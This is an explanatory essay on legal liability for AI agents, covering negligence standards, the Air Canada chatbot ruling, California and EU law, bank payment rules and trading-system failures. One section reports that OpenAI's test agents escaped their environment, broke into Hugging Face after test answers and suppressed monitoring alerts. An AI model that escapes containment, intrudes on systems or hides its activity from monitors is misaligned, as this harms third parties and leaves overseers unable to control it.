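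The weakness of this argument is that the penalty always falls on a person or a company, and people do have freedom to protect. An editor who has to take reasonable care with every AI-drafted sentence about a politician may publish less than one who only has to avoid deliberate or reckless falsehoods. That effect may be acceptable when the penalty is damages, but it is much harder to accept when the penalty is prison, because carelessness alone is not normally enough to convict someone of a serious crime.

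*The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, argues that courts can find intention in an AI system's conduct, because legal intent has never been a description of someone's actual mental state. A man who jokingly signs a contract to sell his farm can be bound by it if the buyer reasonably took him seriously, and courts convict corporations, which have no minds. On this view, a court should ask whether there is good reason to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then attribute that conduct to the people behind it. To support this, Gervais and Nay tested whether agents keep pursuing a goal through repeated failures and whether they devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed.

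This could help the car buyer. If the agent concealed accidents whenever the truth would have lowered the price, a court could treat the concealment as deliberate and let the buyer undo the sale, even though the seller knew nothing. Convicting the seller of a crime on the same basis would be unfair. The comparison with corporations does not justify it, because courts generally infer a corporation's intent from what its employees intended. Gervais and Nay themselves favor only a targeted use of criminal law, based on recklessness and endangerment.

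The law currently imposes duties only on persons, so O'Keefe and colleagues write that telling an AI to follow the law is as meaningless as telling a cow to. They propose giving AI agents legal duties but no rights, and they want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law for their principals.

One way around this is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Kolt points out that California and New York already use this comparison in their laws on advanced AI models, which both refer to the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, expects the comparison to fail as agents do things that no human can, such as delegating work to copies of themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. The comparison also can't work for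 a law written only for AI agents, since no human could break it.

Legal duties on agents would be useful in lawsuits over accidents. An employer has to pay for harm that an employee causes at work, but only if the employee committed a legal wrong. Some scholars want to make an agent's user pay on the same basis, and O'Keefe argues that this requires an agent that can commit a wrong. The duty alone would do little for a victim, because the agent has no money. It also wouldn't solve the pricing problem. Even if an agent could violate the Sherman Act, a court would still have to find an agreement between two programs that never exchanged a message.

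### How careful is careful enough?

Courts that judge AI by an objective standard must decide what to compare it with. A reasonable person is a poor benchmark for software that may be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes that an AI system should count as negligent if it causes injuries more often than humans and AI systems, taken together, do in the same activity.

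Suppose that people drive 90 million miles and cause two accidents per million miles, while AI systems drive 10 million miles and cause one per million. The combined rate is 1.9 accidents per million miles. A new system with a rate of 1.7 meets the standard, and its maker pays for none of its accidents. If AI systems later drive half of the miles and the accident rates of people and AI systems stay the same, the combined rate falls to 1.5, and the system with a rate of 1.7 now counts as negligent. The standard becomes stricter as safer systems spread, and a court can apply it without understanding how the systems work.

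The proposal can be harsh on victims' families. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis confirmed that there would be no liability when a self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone if the system caused fewer accidents than the baseline. Hand's formula could give the family a claim if the maker had skipped a $100 fix that would have prevented the death. The proposal also requires a way to measure harm per unit of activity. Accidents per mile is a reasonable measure for driving, but there is no obvious rate for an agent that answers email one day and rewrites a database the next.

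In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models, because it is flexible enough to cover whatever they turn out to do. But he wants courts to change it in two ways. They should more readily compensate financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They should also borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. This would help the owner of the deleted records, who can show what the agent did but has no access to the developer's test results.

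Advocates of strict liability would not ask whether anyone was careless. The law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, where the company pays for the damage however careful it was. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, who would extend the rule to catastrophic harm from AI, and Gabriel Weil, who combines it with punitive damages.

The best argument for strict liability is that it makes companies pay for the harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. In the customer records example, a tested agent still causes an expected loss of $5,000. If the company earns only $3,000 from using the agent, society would be better off without it. The company will use it anyway under a negligence rule, because it doesn't have to pay for the loss. Strict liability would make it pay the $5,000, so it would stop using the agent.

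Ramakrishnan replies that AI models also benefit people who pay the developer nothing, and that negligence takes better account of this. If the same agent also brings outsiders $10,000 of benefits, strict liability stops a worthwhile project. The better rule therefore depends on whether AI's harms to outsiders are larger than its benefits to them, which probably varies by use. Strict liability seems easier to justify for an agent that can break into computers than for one that sorts email. Neither rule gives a developer much reason to guard against a disaster so large that the developer would go bankrupt before paying for the damage.

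### A bereavement fare

Judges had to decide such cases before scholars agreed on a theory. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied after travelling. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow this.

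Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

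Moffatt won on *negligent misrepresentation*, which covers careless false statements and requires no intent to deceive. A fraud claim would probably have failed, because nobody at the airline had decided to mislead anyone. Rivers did not examine how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and the airline provided no information about this. He concluded that the airline had not taken reasonable care because the answers were contradictory and it had no good explanation for them. This reasoning is close to the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan recommends and, in practice, to strict liability. The decision is a small-claims ruling that other courts need not follow, and it concerned a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, not an agent that acted on its own.

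### Two legislatures

California has banned the kind of argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill that created the law, Assembly Bill 316, passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), although TechNet, a technology industry group, and the state's Chamber of Commerce had opposed it.

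AB 316 mainly stops defendants from blaming the software, so that the court examines what people did. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and blame other people or companies. A developer that may not argue "the agent did it by itself" can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, which is often the same point. The law also creates no new duty. Victims still have to rely on existing rules, such as California's general negligence statute, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

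The European Union has gone further, but only for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court may consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that appears likely.

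These rules cover individuals for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not for purely financial loss, so they would not have helped Moffatt or a shopper whose agent overpays for a ticket. They also exclude property and data that people use only for their work. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help victims prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Each country's ordinary rules on contract and fault therefore still govern much of the damage that software agents are likely to do, such as bad purchases and lost business records.

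### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to attack it. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents were apparently after the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

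California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state's argument follows Hand's logic that an owner has to take more care when a storm threatens. It also complicates the view of testing as a precaution, because here the test was the dangerous activity.

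California's claims are unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It did not plead negligence. Florida included negligence and product liability when it sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

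California's choice of claims has some advantages for the state. A negligence claim mainly lets a victim recover losses, and the most obvious victim here is Hugging Face. With a nuisance claim, the state can ask a judge to order changes before anyone else suffers harm. The unfair competition claim rests partly on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards. People made those statements, so the court can judge them without deciding what 700 agents intended. Public nuisance is a less natural fit because its classic examples are blocked roads and polluted water. The court will have to decide whether the risk of future break-ins interferes with a public right in the same way.

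The state wants court orders, repayment of money, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misled customer as a violation, but the orders to change how OpenAI tests its models probably matter more.

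OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general on industry standards. The company also says it notified the affected organizations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

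If this were a negligence case, OpenAI could not fully defend itself by showing that other labs have the same problem, because a whole industry can be careless. In an earlier case about tugs, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners responsible for not carrying working radios that would have picked up storm warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply them. But evidence that every leading lab has struggled to contain its agents could help OpenAI by suggesting that adequate precautions are harder or more expensive than California assumes.

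The case also illustrates a problem that Ramakrishnan sees in any liability imposed after the event. Developers are best placed to discover how their models misbehave, but a developer that expects lawsuits has a reason not to look, or not to publish what it finds. Boone reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Yet the state also accuses OpenAI of publishing too little, since it had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. Ramakrishnan proposes regulating in advance, by giving government bodies or neutral experts the power to check that developers investigate these risks. A developer would then have to report an escaped agent even if the report could be used against it in court.

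## How do banks and payment systems know who gave the order?

A bank has seconds to decide whether to make a payment, so it can't find out what the customer wanted. Instead, it relies on *authentication*, which means checking that whoever gives an instruction is the person entitled to give it. It checks a password, a card or a fingerprint, and assumes that the customer is the one using it.

That assumption fails when a customer gives an AI agent her login. Under US rules for bank accounts, she will probably bear the loss if the agent buys the wrong thing, but not if a thief steals and uses the login. The hardest cases are those in which somebody deceives or hacks an agent she chose.

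### Known, held or part of the body

Authentication uses three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something she has, such as a card or phone; and a physical trait, such as her fingerprint or face. EU rules on *strong customer authentication* generally require two of the three, so a thief who finds a card still needs the PIN.

A PIN identifies a customer only if she keeps it secret, so it no longer does once she gives it to a software agent. A phone identifies her because she usually carries it, but an agent running on that phone can use it while she is asleep. A fingerprint is better evidence that she is present, since she can't give it to an agent. But she may use it just once, to approve the agent's access, and after that the bank knows only that she was present when she set the agent up.

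Voices and faces are weaker evidence of identity than they used to be. They were never secret, so a bank employee who recognised a customer's voice on the phone was relying on the difficulty of imitating it well. That difficulty was a latent constraint in Surden's sense, and AI models that generate speech and video have largely removed it. If the bank hangs up and calls the number it already has for the customer, an imitator can't pass the check just by sounding like her, because he also needs access to her phone.

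Requiring two kinds of evidence protects people from thieves but also hinders agents acting for them. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, an article by the payment processor Worldpay, warns that the EU rules as written can stop an agent's purchase from going through. The customer could approve each payment on her phone, but then she has to be available whenever the agent makes a purchase. After fifty requests, she may also approve them without looking, as many of Anthropic's testers did.

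Britain is considering changes to its version of these rules. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* forecasts that the Treasury will respond to a consultation on authentication and agent payments by the end of 2026, and that the Financial Conduct Authority will publish policy statements in 2027 and 2028. The EU's Digital Fairness Act, proposed on November 11, 2026 and not yet law, would cover contracts that AI agents make for consumers. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, the act would require settings that let consumers control their agents, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

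### What counts as unauthorised?

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, govern electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. They protect customers against unauthorised payments, and the bank must prove that a disputed payment was authorised. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it (DLA Piper, 2025).

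If all of that is true, the regulation limits what the customer can lose. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits for a lost or stolen card or code. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss owes at most $50. A customer who takes longer owes at most $500 if she reports it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the first unauthorized payment. If she misses that deadline, there is no limit on what she can lose from unauthorized payments made after the 60 days and before she tells the bank.

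Suppose a woman learns on Monday that somebody has stolen her debit card. The thief spends $200 on Tuesday and $300 on Thursday, and she calls the bank on Friday. If the bank can show that an earlier call would have prevented Thursday's payment, she owes $350, which is $50 of Tuesday's payment and all of Thursday's.

These deadlines assume that a person notices a missing card and reads her statements. Someone whose agent pays all her bills may do neither. But Benton notes that a third party can notify the bank for a customer, though the bank may ask for proof that the third party is acting for her. So an agent that checked her account every morning might protect her better than she would herself.

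Under the regulation, a bank can't hold a customer liable for more of an unauthorised payment because she wrote her PIN on her card. But if she gives the card and PIN to a friend, and the friend spends more than she allowed, she may have to bear the whole loss. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that when a consumer supplies credentials so that an agent can make payments, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorised, even if the agent does something she did not intend. She is protected from later payments once she tells the bank that the permission has ended. The rule is reasonable for friends, because the customer chose the friend and the bank doesn't know what she told him.

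Lawyers and bankers disagree about how clearly this applies to software. Goodwin considers the point largely settled for both human and AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper based on a conference of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, calls it "unclear, at best". One reason for doubt is that the exception covers giving access to another person, and an AI agent isn't a person.

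That doubt probably doesn't help the customer much. If a court calls the agent her tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case against Perplexity, then she started the transfer herself. If the court instead attributes the transfer to the company that runs the agent, the payment still counts as authorised because she gave that company her login.

### The wrong coat, the fake shop and the thief

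Suppose she tells an agent to buy a winter coat for under $150, and it spends $400 from her bank account on one that doesn't fit. By the reasoning above, the bank owes her nothing. Worldpay observes that Regulation E has only two categories of payment, authorised and unauthorised, and neither is meant for a payment by an agent that was asked for something cheap and bought something expensive.

The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points to another possible route. The regulation also makes banks correct "incorrect" transfers, and the firm warns that banks may unwittingly end up insuring agents' mistakes. This seems unlikely for the coat, because the bank sent the shop exactly the $400 that the agent had agreed to pay. It would be different if the bank had sent $4,000. Her best hope is probably that the shop accepts returns. (Whether she can cancel the sale itself,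 for example under UETA's rule on errors, is a separate question.)

Now suppose the agent pays a fake shop $150 for a coat that doesn't exist. *Regulation E*, a lawyer's presentation (Aguilar, 2024), distinguishes fraud, where an outsider gets into an account and starts a transfer, from a scam, where the outsider tricks the customer into starting it. A scam payment generally falls outside the definition of an unauthorised transfer, because the customer started it. The agent's payment looks much more like a scam payment than fraud.

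The fake shop might instead get her bank details from the agent and start the $150 transfer itself. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, counts person-to-person transfers as unauthorised if someone makes them with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained through deception. The CFPB wrote this in 2021, presumably with deceived people in mind, but there is no obvious reason to treat deceived software differently. The customer loses $150 to the same criminal either way, but she probably gets it back only if the criminal, not her agent, sent the payment order.

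The easiest case is a thief who steals a card number and has his own agent spend the money. He had no authority, whether he or his software entered the number. Fake agents are only slightly harder. The Consumer Bankers Association expects criminals to offer apps that look like shopping agents but collect bank logins. Willingly handing over a login would normally count against a customer, but here the criminal obtained it through deception, so the CFPB's guidance should protect her.

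### Can a bank change the answer in its terms?

In November 2026, several large US banks rewrote their terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, says Citibank now treats everything an outside agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even if the agent is hacked. PNC and Citizens also changed their terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that from November 24 the bank may treat an AI tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer. The full agreement, quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), lets the bank do this "without further verification".

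When an agent buys the wrong coat, these terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already implies, but they may go too far when a hacker is involved. Benton explains that a bank's agreement can't make a consumer bear more of the loss from an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. If a hacker steals a login from an agent's developer and empties the account, the transfer is unauthorised regardless of the bank's terms. The bank has a better argument if the hacker takes control of the agent and has it send the order, because the customer gave that agent access. In December 2026, PYMNTS reported in *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* that regulators were examining whether such liability policies are unfair.

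Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Under the May 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement*, customers who let someone else use their account accept responsibility for that person's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend". But each of these people, whom the bank calls delegates, needs a separate username and password, and the customer can restrict some delegates to, for example, viewing the balance. The bank therefore knows whether the customer or the delegate gave an order. It loses that information when an agent logs in with the customer's own password, although the customer's responsibility is much the same. Giving agents their own logins and limits would restore it without a new idea of what an agent is.

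Some banks block or restrict AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi does not let outside agents log in or make payments, but lets customers share read-only information with certain providers. JPMorgan Chase is blocking agents until it has built its own protections. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, at least while it works out who is liable.

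Banks also have a financial reason to restrict agents, which could move customers' idle savings to accounts that pay more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Albu cites an economist's estimate that paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined profits. The security risks are real, but a bank that only wanted to keep its deposits would impose the same restrictions.

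### Disputing a card payment

Card customers often have more protection than Regulation E requires. The major card networks have voluntarily promised that cardholders won't pay for unauthorised transactions. They also run a system of *chargebacks*, in which the customer's bank reverses a payment and the shop often bears the cost. For credit cards, a separate federal rule, Regulation Z, lets customers dispute charges for goods that never arrived or arrived damaged.

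The choice of card therefore matters when an agent pays a fake shop. A credit card customer can dispute the charge because the coat never came. The rule depends on what happened to the goods, so it applies equally whether a person or an agent did the shopping. It doesn't help the customer who received the $400 coat, because that coat arrived undamaged and exactly as the agent ordered it.

Customers will probably try to dispute that purchase anyway. In *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects people whose agents book the wrong hotel or buy the wrong bag to seek refunds through returns and chargebacks. The Consumer Bankers Association adds that the dispute system was built for human purchases and a small number of claims. If one widely used agent made ten million purchases a month and got one in a thousand wrong in the same way, banks and shops could face 10,000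 similar disputes every month.

Card networks have only begun to adapt. Visa introduced duties for companies that run agent platforms on October 24, 2026, but Chargeflow says Visa created no separate dispute rules for agents. Banks still have to fit an agent's mistake into the dispute categories they use for people. American Express went further in April 2026 with what the Payments Association describes as the first protection from a card scheme for purchases made by agents.

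Agents may also pay in ways that offer less protection. Shops pay a fee on each card payment, which helps to fund refunds and disputes. Some technology and cryptocurrency companies are building alternatives to cards, such as payment in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that an agent looking for the lowest price will choose one of these systems. A person might give up the right to dispute a payment for a 2% discount, but she can't make that choice if she doesn't know the agent has made it for her.

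### Recording what the customer allowed

A bank can see what an AI agent spent but not what the customer told the agent to spend. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a PYMNTS report from a banking conference, raises this problem. Payment companies are trying to include more of the customer's instructions in the payment itself.

Many of their schemes replace the card number with a *token*, a substitute number that the network can restrict to a particular device or use. Consumer Reports' *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* describes a trial purchase by the consumer organisation's own shopping agent. Visa turned the customer's card into a token authorised for purchases and tied it to the customer's device, so that it could link the payment to that device. Another company, Skyfire, supplied credentials that identified the agent to the shop. The agent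 then bought the product and confirmed the delivery details.

In September 2026, a group of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose customers' card details (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Tokens address this risk because a thief who steals a token tied to one device can do much less with it than with a card number. But the token shows only that the customer once connected her card to the agent, not that she wanted the coat the agent is buying.

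To tell whether an AI agent kept to a customer's instructions, a payment scheme has to record her limits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes protocols for telling a shop how far an agent's authority extends, and recommends that developers also keep logs of what the agent did and why. If a customer's $150 limit were sent with the payment, her bank or the shop could refuse a $400 coat before any money moved. Software can check a price, a shop or a date this way, but it can't easily check whether a coat is warm or concert seats are decent, so disputes about quality will remain.

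A recorded limit could also change who bears the loss. A bank can reasonably decline to refund a customer whose instructions it never saw, but refusing is much harder to justify if the bank received the $150 limit and paid $400 anyway. Banks therefore have a reason to avoid receiving the limit unless a payment network or regulator requires them to.

Several companies are building these schemes. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in 2025 to secure communication between shops and agents, according to FStech's *Banks, bots and buying*. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reports that Visa has since brought its token system to OpenAI's models, and that Mastercard and 30 other companies have released a rival called Agent Pay. Google has a protocol too. A bank that can read only one scheme can make little use of a limit recorded in another. EMVCo, which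 sets technical standards for card payments, has formed a task force on the problem, and Digital Transactions (2026) reports that it may add a marker for payments made by agents.

EMVCo is also considering a feature called "Know Your Agent", a name that echoes "know your customer", the term for the identity checks banks carry out when someone opens an account. Those checks establish who the customer is, and the bank then relies on authentication to connect her to each later order. If an agent places the order, identifying the agent would connect the order to the customer only if the bank can also tell whose agent it is, because thousands of customers may use the same one.

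### Who should pay for an agent's mistakes?

Banks mostly want the customer to bear the loss, as their new terms show. They argue that the customer chose the agent and that banks can't see inside it. Retailers fear that the loss will fall on them. Retail TouchPoints warns of a "liability gap" that could make shops responsible for mistakes they never anticipated. The Consumer Bankers Association accepts that shops may face chargebacks even when a customer authorised the agent.

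A New York enforcement attorney told a panel covered by PYMNTS that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* calls for transparency and accountability but leaves liability for an agent's mistakes to later discussions.

The attorney's position is convincing for a clear instruction such as a $150 limit, which the developer can make the agent obey. It is less convincing when a shopper asks for "a nice coat" and dislikes the colour, since no developer could prevent that. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce terms that put the whole burden on users, so developers' disclaimers may not protect them. Goodwin expects the important legal fights to be between users and the companies that make payments for them, because users have little claim against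 their banks.

Lawmakers have not settled the question. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance during 2026, while state attorneys general urged Congress to act. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new legislation may be unnecessary and suggests that banks, shops and developers agree on private rules like those of the card networks. Such rules can be generous to customers, as the networks' promise not to charge cardholders for unauthorised payments shows. But they bind only the companies that join, and a developer that does not want to pay for its agent's mistakes could send the payments through a system without such rules.

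## What happened when trading and withdrawals outran human speed?

A bank or card network usually learns that an agent has bought the wrong thing when the customer complains, which is soon enough to dispute a single purchase. In stock markets, where programs began replacing human traders decades before AI agents existed, software has made thousands of wrong trades before anyone could complain. Machine-learning programs now account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets, according to Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*.

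After two expensive trading failures, regulators stopped relying on people to notice errors in time and required automatic limits. Bank deposits have no equivalent limits, and banks still depend on most customers moving their money slowly or not at all.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already falling, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. At 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 3.9%. It lost another 573 points in the next five minutes, leaving it 9.16% below the previous day's close, according to testimony by the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m.

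In a joint report that September, the SEC and the regulator of futures markets traced the crash to an investment firm that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. At 2:32 the firm started a program set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price.

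The program was set to sell faster when trading was heavy, on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep what it was selling. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied and then began to rise.

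Individual shares had a different problem. Many trading firms' programs had paused so that people could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed most of the real bids at once. Some orders to sell at the best available price were then matched with bids of one cent, which dealers had posted only to meet a duty to quote a price and never expected anyone to accept. A person would have seen that a cent was not a serious price for a share in a large company. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

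The joint report's account may be incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with 22 criminal counts, according to doc.surf's *2010 flash crash*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

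### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, an error in its software cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight was updating its order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The new code reused the setting that had switched on the old function, so orders with that setting started the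 function on the eighth server. Because the counter had been moved, the function did not stop when a customer's order was complete.

After trading opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders set off millions of new ones. Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

Knight's staff had two chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, had no automatic alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the positions grew at a steady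 rate, they passed $2 million in about a second, so nobody could have enforced the limit by watching a screen.

People could still have prevented most of the loss, which averaged about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the router after five minutes might have limited it to around $50 million. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those too.

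### Halts, limits and kill switches

In May 2010, exchanges halted the whole stock market only if it fell by at least 10%, so the Flash Crash did not trigger a halt. Within weeks, exchanges began to pause trading in single stocks whose prices moved too far too fast. The rule was temporary at first, and FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee recommended keeping it in a modified form. Since 2013, exchanges have also refused trades outside a moving band around each stock's recent price, and a 7% fall now halts the whole market. The SEC also banned placeholder quotes far from the current price.

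A trading halt limits the damage after bad orders reach an exchange. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, is meant to stop them before they leave the broker. It requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that are obviously wrong, are duplicated or exceed preset financial limits. A broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

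The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. Knight checked orders on their way into the router but not on their way out, and its reviews never considered whether the router could malfunction. Its chief executive had signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have said that its controls did comply. Neither he nor the eight senior employees who had signed a similar text for him noticed the difference. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That is less than 3% of what the error had cost, so the loss was probably a better warning to other brokers than the penalty.

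The European Union has gone further since 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs before using them, have monitoring that alerts staff within five seconds, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once (a "kill functionality").

### Have the repairs worked?

Later episodes suggest that automatic limits work fairly well against sudden errors, but that warnings to people still don't. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but mistyped and created an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had contained 711 warnings, but it showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 and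 criticised it for having no limit that would have rejected the whole order.

Halts can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which normally trade close to the value of the shares they hold. Dealers could not work out that value while some of the shares were not trading, so they stopped bidding, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

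The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though prices kept falling for a while. A halt helps prevent trades at prices that nobody would defend after a minute's thought, like the one-cent trades of 2010, but it has much less effect when people have thought about it and still want to sell.

### Banks need slow customers

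Customers can withdraw money from an ordinary bank account at any time, but banks lend much of it for years because most customers leave their money in place. *Assessing Bank Resilience to a Funding Shock* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that deposits make up about two-thirds of US banks' liabilities and describes them as a stable and cheap source of long-term funding.

International banking rules quantify this slowness. Under the *liquidity coverage ratio*, a large bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. The assumed withdrawal rates for that period are 3% to 5% for the most stable household deposits and 40% for uninsured deposits that ordinary companies don't need for daily business. A bank with $60 billion in these household deposits and $40 billion in these company deposits would have to be ready to pay out up to $19 billion in a month.

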